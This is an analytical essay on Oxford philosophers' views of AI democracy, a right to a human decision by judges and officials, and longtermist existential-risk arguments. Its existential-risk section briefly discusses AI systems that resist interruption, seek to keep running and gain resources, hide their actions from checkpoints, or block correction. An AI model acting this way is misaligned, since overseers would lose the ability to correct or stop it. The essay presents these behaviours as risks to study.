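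He cites Taiwan's use of Pol.is as evidence that this can work, but gives no figures. Participants on Pol.is vote on each other's short statements and can add their own, but they cannot reply to each other. The software groups people who vote alike and picks out statements with support across the groups. Taiwan used it in a 2015 consultation on how to regulate Uber. Audrey Tang, now a fellow at the Institute, helped introduce it there.

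Taiwan's experience shows that software can organise the views of far more people than would fit in a room. It is weaker evidence for mass deliberation, because people on Pol.is do not exchange reasons. The platform adds up their votes, which is close to the automated democracy that Tasioulas rejects. Participants in the Uber consultation were also self-selected and a tiny share of Taiwan's 23 million people, and the result did not bind the government.

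Choosing citizens by lot avoids some of these problems but leaves most people out. In a country with 50 million adults, a new council of 500 every month would involve 300,000 people over 50 years, or 0.6 per cent of adults. Such councils may be a good way to get informed advice, but they would not give most citizens the experience of governing. Mass consultation on a single question looks feasible, but the continuous participation Tasioulas hopes for remains unproven.

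Tasioulas would also extend democratic participation to companies' decisions. Meta's Oversight Board, a group of about two dozen experts, reviews whether the company's decisions respect the right to free speech. Tasioulas asks why so few people should define a company's duties to users around the world. He doubts that a more democratic body would have accepted a remit that leaves out the rights of Meta's content moderators, many of whom look at disturbing images for very low pay. But users might care more about their own posts than about the moderators' working conditions, and he offers no evidence otherwise.

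The fifth proposition is that classical democracy could be a basis for global rules on AI. The legal scholar Anu Bradford predicts that liberal democracies will form a coalition to counter China's model of state control. Tasioulas thinks a commitment to democracy alone could attract more countries. The US and EU could cooperate without settling their differences over free speech, and so could India and states like Hungary that claimed to be democratic but rejected liberalism. He expects demand for political participation to grow even in China.

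So far, governments have also been divided over who should lead on AI governance. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. The US and the EU objected. A shared belief in democracy would not settle which institution countries should use.

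### The right to a human decision

Tasioulas argued for a new human right in the 2023 Elson Ethics Lecture at Windsor Castle, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Tasioulas, 2023). He began with the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's question of which tasks people ought to give to computers, whatever computers become able to do. Weizenbaum came to this question after writing the early chatbot Eliza in the 1960s as something of a parody of psychotherapy. He was alarmed when people confided in it and doctors proposed using it to treat patients.

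Tasioulas asks whether people have a human right to have certain decisions made by other humans. Such a right could impose three duties:

- to let people opt out of an automated decision
- to let them appeal from an automated decision to a human
- to refrain from automating the decision at all, whatever the people affected prefer

The right would not cover traffic lights, which are too trivial. It might cover decisions to kill, imprison, hire or dismiss someone, or to admit them to university. Tasioulas does not claim special authority to draw up the list, and focuses on the example of a judge.

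Tasioulas takes the case for AI judges seriously. One argument is efficiency. India has a backlog of 30 million cases and Brazil 80 million, and a legal right is worth little to someone who cannot afford to enforce it or has to wait years. Another is consistency. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe two US asylum judges, one of whom admitted 5 per cent of applicants and the other 88 per cent. If their caseloads were alike, at least 83 of every 100 applicants would have got a different answer from the other judge. Tasioulas's idea of incommensurability can excuse some variation between judges, but it is hard to see how it could excuse that much. An algorithm would treat identical cases identically, but it would also repeat any mistake in its rules.

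The remaining argument is about the quality of the decisions. The American legal scholar Eugene Volokh proposes a legal version of the Turing test, in which a panel of expert lawyers compares judgments written by humans and by AI. If the AI's judgments are at least as persuasive, he sees no good reason to insist on a human judge. He thinks that only the result matters and that preferring the familiar human process is irrational.

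Tasioulas said in 2023 that no system was close to passing this test. Language models have improved so much since then that opponents of AI judges can no longer rely on that claim. His main argument does not depend on it, because he supposes that a machine could pass and gives three reasons why the process would still matter.

The first is explainability. A defendant needs to know why they lost to judge whether the decision was lawful and to challenge it. A machine-learning system's decision may have no explanation that even its designers can understand, or only one that is too technical for the defendant. The explanation may also fail to justify the decision. Lex Machina, for example, predicts the outcome of US patent cases more accurately than patent lawyers do, but it uses data such as the names of the judges and law firms and the value of the claim.

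His second reason is answerability. A human judge can commit to upholding the law and take responsibility for a particular sentence, while the responsibility of a system's designers is distant and spread among many people. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami found that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even when they knew a human might make more errors, though Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. Tasioulas thinks the offenders have noticed something important, which is that punishment respects a person as a responsible agent, and may do so most fully when the punisher is also a responsible agent.

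Tasioulas calls the third reason solidarity. Judge and defendant are both rational beings who can understand and follow the same law. They also share the human condition, so merciful judges can see that they might have ended up in the defendant's place. Tasioulas thinks the same lenient sentence would not express the same thing if a machine passed it.

### If the machine explained itself well

If an AI judge gave legal reasons that any defendant could follow, this would answer most of the argument from explainability, provided that those reasons had produced the decision. Volokh's test does not check this, because a system could base its verdict on the value of the claim and then write a persuasive legal argument for it. Human judges can also hide their real reasons this way, but a machine might do better than a human if engineers could verify that its explanations were genuine.

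The argument from answerability would still partly hold, because giving good reasons for a sentence is different from taking responsibility for it. A human judge could take that responsibility by reviewing the machine's reasoning and adopting the decision. However, people tend to defer to a machine even when the final decision is officially theirs, a tendency known as automation bias, and a judge with five minutes for each case would be answerable in name only. The argument therefore supports genuine human review and a right of appeal more strongly than a ban on AI in the courtroom.

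Solidarity would be unaffected, because it depends on the judge being human rather than on what the judge writes. It is also the hardest of the three to weigh. Tasioulas accepts that its value shrinks, and may disappear, if human judges systematically get the law wrong. A prisoner who has waited three years for trial might reasonably give up solidarity for a correct verdict next week. Another might not, which is a good reason to let defendants choose. But it would be a poor choice if the machine were available tomorrow and a human judge only after three years.

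So the remaining arguments support opting out and appealing better than they support a ban. Tasioulas also suggests that people may have a right to live in a society where humans make enough of the important decisions, even if each society can choose which ones. Such a right would justify some bans that no individual defendant could demand, but it is unclear how many decisions would be enough.

He expects critics to say that he compares real machines with ideal judges, when many human judges explain themselves badly and show little mercy. He replies that people can at least hope for clear explanations and mercy from a human. That is true, but the hope means more to a defendant who has a reasonable chance of getting such a judge.

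### From a moral argument to international law

Versions of the right already exist in law. In *From digital rights to international human rights*, Shany traces it to a 1978 French law that restricted decisions based only on automated profiling. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. China's 2021 privacy law also lets people reject some automated decisions. Shany argued in 2023 that the right was well on its way to becoming a universal human right, and that a UN resolution recognising it could speed this up.

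Shany's white paper of November 2025 proposes an international AI bill of human rights. It would cover access to AI, privacy, freedom from algorithmic bias, transparency, protection from manipulation, human decisions and human contact, and accountability for harm. Shany thinks current laws leave gaps. At a consultation in London that Rivers describes in *London Consultations*, he criticised the EU's AI Act for being too specific and exempting national security, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI for being too general. In a shorter public statement, *Is it time to reconsider our human rights* (Shany, 2025), he warned that protections may be too expensive or impossible to add later.

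Shany's version of the right to a human decision is more detailed than Tasioulas's. It covers decisions about immigration, welfare, jobs, credit and health treatment, but not social media feeds or special offers. It also covers AI recommendations that officials routinely follow, to address automation bias. Calculating taxes or issuing parking fines by machine could be acceptable if people can appeal effectively. He would usually respect a person's clear preference for an AI decision, but not in criminal cases or life-and-death healthcare decisions, where he thinks society has its own interest in keeping humans closely involved. Here he goes further than the arguments about a self-explaining judge seem to justify.

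He also thinks the GDPR's exceptions are too generous for a human right. They allow automated decisions for contracts, under national laws with safeguards, or with explicit consent.

The experts Shany consulted disagreed about whether the world needs a new bill. Some preferred to let courts and scholars develop existing law, and many human rights lawyers fear that adding rights will devalue the old ones. The UN's human rights office also worked from existing law in its June 2026 report, which the University of Padova Human Rights Centre describes in *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. The report sets out states' present obligations and builds on human rights due diligence, meaning checks for possible harm to people's rights. Most of those Shany consulted thought a global treaty unlikely, so he recommends starting with a non-binding declaration. The Universal Declaration of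 Human Rights was non-binding in 1948, and governments turned it into treaties in 1966.

The UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote on 6 October 2026. It is the Council's first detailed resolution devoted only to AI and human rights. Thirteen states from four UN regions sponsored the text, which has 23 operative paragraphs. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*, Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it "falls short in several ways".

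According to La Télé's *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026), the Council wants a human to check every decision involving AI and wants a ban on uses of AI that violate human rights. The call for a ban is a notable advance, since Global Partners Digital (2023), an advocacy group, had complained that an earlier resolution left out a recommendation to halt or ban such systems. But human oversight is a weaker protection than the right Shany described in 2023, because an official could check every decision while the people affected still had no way to refuse the use of AI.

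### Rights, majorities and care

Tasioulas supports a new human right but denies that human rights can be the whole of AI ethics. In the Elson Lecture he gives the example of a man who lets ChatGPT run his love life, which may be unromantic or even perverse but need not violate anyone's rights. Shany presents his bill as an addition to ethical and technical safeguards, but he finds ethical standards "often too vague and subjective" for holding companies to account and wants to express more of people's needs as rights. Tasioulas would probably reply that turning a concern into a right makes it easier to enforce but can misdescribe what is wrong.

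The right to a human decision is in deeper tension with Tasioulas's account of democracy. If a majority voted, after a full and fair debate, to replace criminal judges with AI, citizens would keep their votes, their free speech and their education. The country could still be a classical democracy, yet the law might violate the right to a human decision. A supreme court that struck it down would be doing what Tasioulas criticises in his Engelsberg Ideas essay, which lists supreme court judges among the unaccountable elites who limit citizens' options. Shany and Tasioulas both want democratic bodies to work out what human rights require in detail. That gives the rights more legitimacy, but it also lets a majority define them narrowly.

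Caroline Green's work on AI in social care deals with these questions in a setting where human contact is much of the service. Her white paper, written with participants in the 2025 summit, is a small-scale example of the participation Tasioulas recommends. Shany has argued for *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* as well as a right to a human decision, and his white paper lists old-age and disability care among the services that providers should not offer only through AI if the person objects.

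A care worker could still use AI to write up notes after a visit. A council that let software decide who qualified for care would have to offer a human decision or a proper appeal. If it replaced visits with a chatbot, it would have to respect a person's refusal. An opt-out is less useful to someone with advanced dementia, who may not understand the choice or may take the chatbot for a person. Someone else would have to object for them, or the provider would have to rule out replacing their visits from the start. Even then, the right could guarantee only that a human came. A carer who was rushed and never listened might not violate anyone's rights, and it would still take an ethics of care to explain what was wrong with the visit.

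## Existential risk: how the Institute's philosophers differ from the Future of Humanity Institute

Shany's bill and Green's research on care are about people whom AI already affects, whereas FHI's best-known argument is about people who do not exist yet and rests on how many of them there could be.

### The size of the future

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, counts extinction as an existential risk, along with other outcomes such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. To explain why extinction is special, he borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild.

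Bostrom then estimates the loss by assuming that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century. That makes 10 million centuries with a billion lives in each, or 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would therefore save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives (100 million) in expectation. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad quotes Bostrom calling this estimate conservative because it leaves out space colonisation and minds that run as software.

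Bostrom draws a rule of thumb from this, which he calls "maxipok": maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He thinks many theories of value support giving priority to existential risks.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, made the case for general readers in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He put the chance of one caused by AI with goals that conflict with humanity's at about one in ten, and by all natural causes together at about one in 10,000. These are Ord's considered judgements, not the output of a model, and a reader can fairly doubt them. But they make the risk alarming even without counting future generations. If half of his AI risk is a risk of everyone dying, each of the 8 billion people now alive has a one-in-twenty chance of being killed, which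 amounts to 400 million deaths in expectation. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure*, Ord still gives the future a central place, and says that the thought of a "wonderful and vast future" makes him think harder about present dangers.

Much of FHI's practical work did not need the arithmetic, since someone who cared only about people alive today could want it too. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI studied how to build a learning system that does not learn to stop people from interrupting it. FHI also housed a centre on the governance of AI. Dafoe and Prunkl presented the centre's work in *AI Governance and Ethics* (2020) to an Oxford seminar on AI ethics, months before the Institute had its first team.

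### What Tasioulas objects to

In *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Tasioulas wrote that general AI lay "at best in the very remote future" and warned that remote possibilities could distract people from pressing problems. He was then at King's College London, and the work was supported by a grant from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

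He begins that article's discussion of threats with criminals and terrorists, who might build harmful systems or feed false data to useful ones. He then turns to governments, which he thinks may be the worst offenders, and mentions China's social credit scheme as well as predictive policing and the intertwining of state surveillance with corporate data-gathering in democracies. He considers the threat to democracy one of the gravest, citing political advertising that exploits personal data, automated accounts that pose as people, and forged recordings. He sees a race against time, because citizens need democratic institutions to control AI and AI may damage those institutions first. He discusses machines that subjugate or exterminate humanity only after these other threats.

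In his 2022 Daedalus essay, Tasioulas gave three reasons for concentrating on narrow AI, systems that do limited tasks such as recognising faces. He argued that AGI was seriously doubtful in the foreseeable future, that the idea of intelligence behind it was faulty, and that attention to it often distracted people from more immediate questions. In a footnote, he wrote that effective altruism "arguably" expressed a view of ethics that was depoliticised and conservative in its effect.

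Tasioulas (2025) has since sharpened his political criticism in *To the shoemakers and the ship-builders*, arguing that talk of safety and existential risk has helped to limit democratic control of AI because it favours experts and pushes aside the experience of ordinary citizens.

### How near AGI is

The forecast looks worse now than when it was made. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time it takes a skilled person, before a system fails more than half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025, METR put this length at about an hour for the best model then available. It estimated that the length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or more than tripled each year. Models have improved a lot since then.

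METR's tasks mostly involve software, and AGI has to match people across the full range of cognitive work, so these results do not show when AGI will arrive. But they do make its supposed remoteness a poor reason to ignore it. Dealing with narrow AI first makes sense if AGI is decades away or if preparing for it is quick, but by late 2026 neither was a safe assumption.

FHI's argument depends much less on when a catastrophe would happen. A catastrophe in 200 years would destroy nearly as much of the future Bostrom describes as one next year, though people would have more time to prevent it and less idea of how to do so.

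Forecasts also influence the people who hear them. The Institute for Ethics in AI describes Carissa Véliz's *Prophecy* (2026) as exploring the power of prediction from ancient oracles to AI. She has also warned about that power in a TED talk. Her warning applies to anyone who announces that AGI is imminent, but a confident statement that it is remote can also shape policy.

### Whether the subject distracts people

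Researchers have tested part of the claim about distraction. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. The headlines about catastrophic risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms.

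This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which worry is a fixed quantity and one fear displaces another. But ministers have limited time and funders have limited money, and survey answers given after reading a few headlines are weak evidence of how they divide either. The evidence from policy since 2023 is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI came in October 2023, after months of public warnings about extinction, and still dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk concerned catastrophic dangers. The organisers said that existing national and international bodies were better placed to handle the other harms.

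Tasioulas's 2025 complaint is harder to test because it concerns what people think ethics is. If "safety" comes to mean everything that matters about AI, a system that sentences people without giving reasons may be considered safe, even if everyone still worries about bias.

Others in Oxford have made the charge more strongly. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) urged people to recognise when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to concentrate on present problems. They work at the Oxford Internet Institute, a separate body that now shares the Schwarzman Centre, so their view should not be taken as that of the Institute for Ethics in AI. *AI and the falling sky*, a journal article, adds that technology leaders have conflicts of interest when they lead public debate on AI ethics. These conflicts are a reason to check the leaders' claims about extinction, but they do not show that the claims are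 wrong.

Carina Prunkl, who moved from FHI to the Institute's first team, later co-wrote *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) with six others. They complain that scepticism has had plenty of media coverage but little rigorous academic treatment, and they reconstruct and assess three sceptical arguments, including the distraction argument and one about checkpoints. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* gives a version of the checkpoint argument, in which a rogue system would have to overcome many physical limits, and researchers could reduce the danger at several points by solving tangible problems, without making extinction an explicit priority. This is reassuring if trouble develops slowly and visibly, but people might pass a checkpoint without noticing it if a system could hide what it was doing or if companies were racing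 each other.

### Tiny chances and vast numbers

Bostrom's arithmetic implies that a project that cuts the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸ would be worth more than saving 99 million lives for certain. This resembles the argument that the Roman arena was justified if enough spectators enjoyed it. Preventing extinction is a far better cause than amusing a crowd, but a large enough number of possible beneficiaries can still outweigh almost any claim that a living person has.

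Thorstad thinks the estimates are inflated, partly because they neglect later risks. For all 10¹⁶ lives to be lived, humanity would have to survive 10 million centuries. If Ord's one-in-six risk applied in every century, humanity would survive five more centuries on average, because (5/6) + (5/6)² + (5/6)³ and so on adds up to 5. Removing this century's risk completely would raise the average to six, a gain of one century, or a billion lives on Bostrom's assumptions.

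The value of a small reduction in risk shrinks even more. Surviving this century would be worth 6 billion lives, counting this century and the five expected after it. A 10⁻⁸ increase in the chance of surviving it is therefore worth 60 lives, compared with 100 million in Bostrom's calculation. Saving 60 people is well worth doing, but many charities could compete with it.

Longtermists such as Ord answer that the present is unusually dangerous because humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom, and that if people get through the next century or two, the risk will fall to almost nothing. Bostrom's huge numbers would then apply again. But for even a 50 per cent chance of lasting 10 million centuries, the risk would have to average about 1 in 14 million per century. A well-designed superintelligence could perhaps keep humanity that safe, but it is odd to take this for granted while also calling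 AI the largest danger.

In Bio(un)ethical's *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, Thorstad also discusses a problem with the population figures. Bostrom assumes that Earth will hold about as many people as it can sustain, but birth rates have fallen as countries have grown richer, and future generations may choose to have a smaller population.

Emma Curran, now a lecturer at the Institute, has a different objection, which would apply even if the numbers were right. In *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022), Curran draws on the view that many weak claims cannot simply add up to outweigh a strong one. Suppose a government can either treat a child who will otherwise die or spend the money on reducing the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million. Each possible future person would gain only that much chance of living. If the government compares claims one at a time, no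 future person's claim comes close to the child's.

Comparing claims in this way can give bad results in other cases. A vaccine that removes a 1-in-100,000 risk of death from each of 10 million people will save about 100 lives, yet each person's claim to it is tiny beside that of one patient who needs an expensive operation. Most people would probably choose the vaccine. A defender can reply by comparing outcomes, since the vaccine will almost certainly save some people, whereas the extinction project has a 99.999999 per cent chance of making no difference to anyone. Curran argues that longtermist projects do badly whether people judge claims by prospects or by outcomes.

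Both objections are strong against the idea that tiny reductions in risk should override everything else. They are much weaker against an argument based on Ord's estimate of one in ten, because a danger that large gives living people strong claims of their own. The dispute then returns to whether the estimate is sound.

The best criticism of FHI's argument came from philosophers who worked close to FHI, so it would be misleading to say the Institute for Ethics in AI refuted FHI. Thorstad was an affiliate of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a centre for longtermist research that also published Curran's paper. The Institute for Ethics in AI lists Thorstad as a visiting fellow for the summer term of 2026.

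### Whether a dangerous machine must be wise

Stephen Hawking once compared humanity's position to that of ants on land where engineers plan to build a dam. The engineers do not hate ants, but they flood the anthill anyway. In the 2019 article, Tasioulas suggests in reply that a machine with truly superhuman abilities might also be better than people at reasoning about morality and acting on it.

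His footnote points to the opposite view in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end, and argues that almost any level of this skill could be combined with almost any final goal. A machine might even know what morality requires and have no motive to do it. It would probably try to keep running and to control resources, since these help achieve nearly any goal. FHI's worry therefore depends only on what Ober and Tasioulas call cleverness.

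Edward Harcourt has raised a related doubt. According to the Schwarzman Centre's *Unfinished Revolutions*, he thinks the term "artificial intelligence" contains an unstated assumption that humans and machines share a single characteristic. He may well be right, in which case nobody can rank people and machines on one scale of intelligence. But a machine could break into a power station without ranking above people on such a scale.

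Tasioulas largely undermines his own reply a few lines later. He says that human morality suits human limits and possibilities, so machines without a human nature might give little weight to anything people would recognise as moral. He then argues that even just and benevolent machine rulers could hardly avoid taking away people's freedom to govern themselves. This brings him close to Bostrom, who also counts some futures without extinction as catastrophes. They would probably disagree about a comfortable world under kind machines. Tasioulas would object to the loss of self-government in itself, while someone applying maxipok would first have to decide whether such a world was "OK".

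The Institute evidently does not choose its fellows for agreeing with its philosophers. Russell, a senior fellow, sides with Bostrom on existential risk. The Accelerator Fellowship Programme's *Meet Our Fellows* also describes him as president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and it lists Cass Sunstein, whom both Tasioulas and Koralus criticise.

### Who should set the priorities

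An expected-value calculation gives experts a large role. They estimate the probabilities, multiply them by the value of the future and rank the causes. Tasioulas objects that this turns political judgements into technical ones. He is plainly right in part, because no measurement can show how many possible lives are worth a living person's health care, and an expert on pandemics has no special authority to decide it.

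Some researchers on existential risk agree. *Democratising Risk*, by Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, criticises the field for relying on the contestable values of a small, unrepresentative group, and calls for more democratic ways of judging risks. So people can demand democracy and still believe the risks are real. Citizens could hear the evidence and decide to spend a great deal on preventing catastrophe.

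The charge that effective altruism is depoliticised fits FHI only in part. It fits the stereotypical donor who compares charities and leaves institutions as they are. But Dafoe and Prunkl discussed norms, policies and institutions in a 2020 talk, and the University of Oxford's transcript opens with the question of what governance is. A better criticism would be that FHI studied how power over AI should work without involving the public much.

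Longtermists can fairly reply that future people cannot vote. A majority could damage the planet or accept a dangerous technology for the sake of the next few years, and the people harmed later would have had no say. Democracies sometimes protect later generations through constitutions and environmental law, but majority rule does not guarantee it. But experts who speak for future people have to guess what those people would want.

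Harcourt's essays are not about extinction, but they show how difficult that guess is. *Beyond Regulation* tells of a Prussian king who rejected the argument for railways because he did not care whether he reached Potsdam a few hours earlier. The railways came, and people learned to value speed. Harcourt expects AI to change what people value in ways nobody can now anticipate. If so, a judgement today about which futures would fulfil humanity's potential may look as strange to later generations as the king's indifference does now. This is less of a problem for preventing extinction, since nobody can value anything if nobody is there, but it is a serious problem for the other half of Bostrom's definition, which requires someone to judge which surviving civilisations would count as failures.

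Harcourt also distrusts stories in which AI is the villain. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026), he recalls a notice taped to a railway station till that told staff to smile when giving change. He argues that people who treated each other as machines should not be surprised to have built chatbots that imitate sympathy, and that blaming AI lets them avoid looking at themselves. FHI's researchers could accept much of this, since the machine they feared would be pursuing a goal that people had given it. But admitting the mistake would not help if the machine prevented anyone from correcting it.
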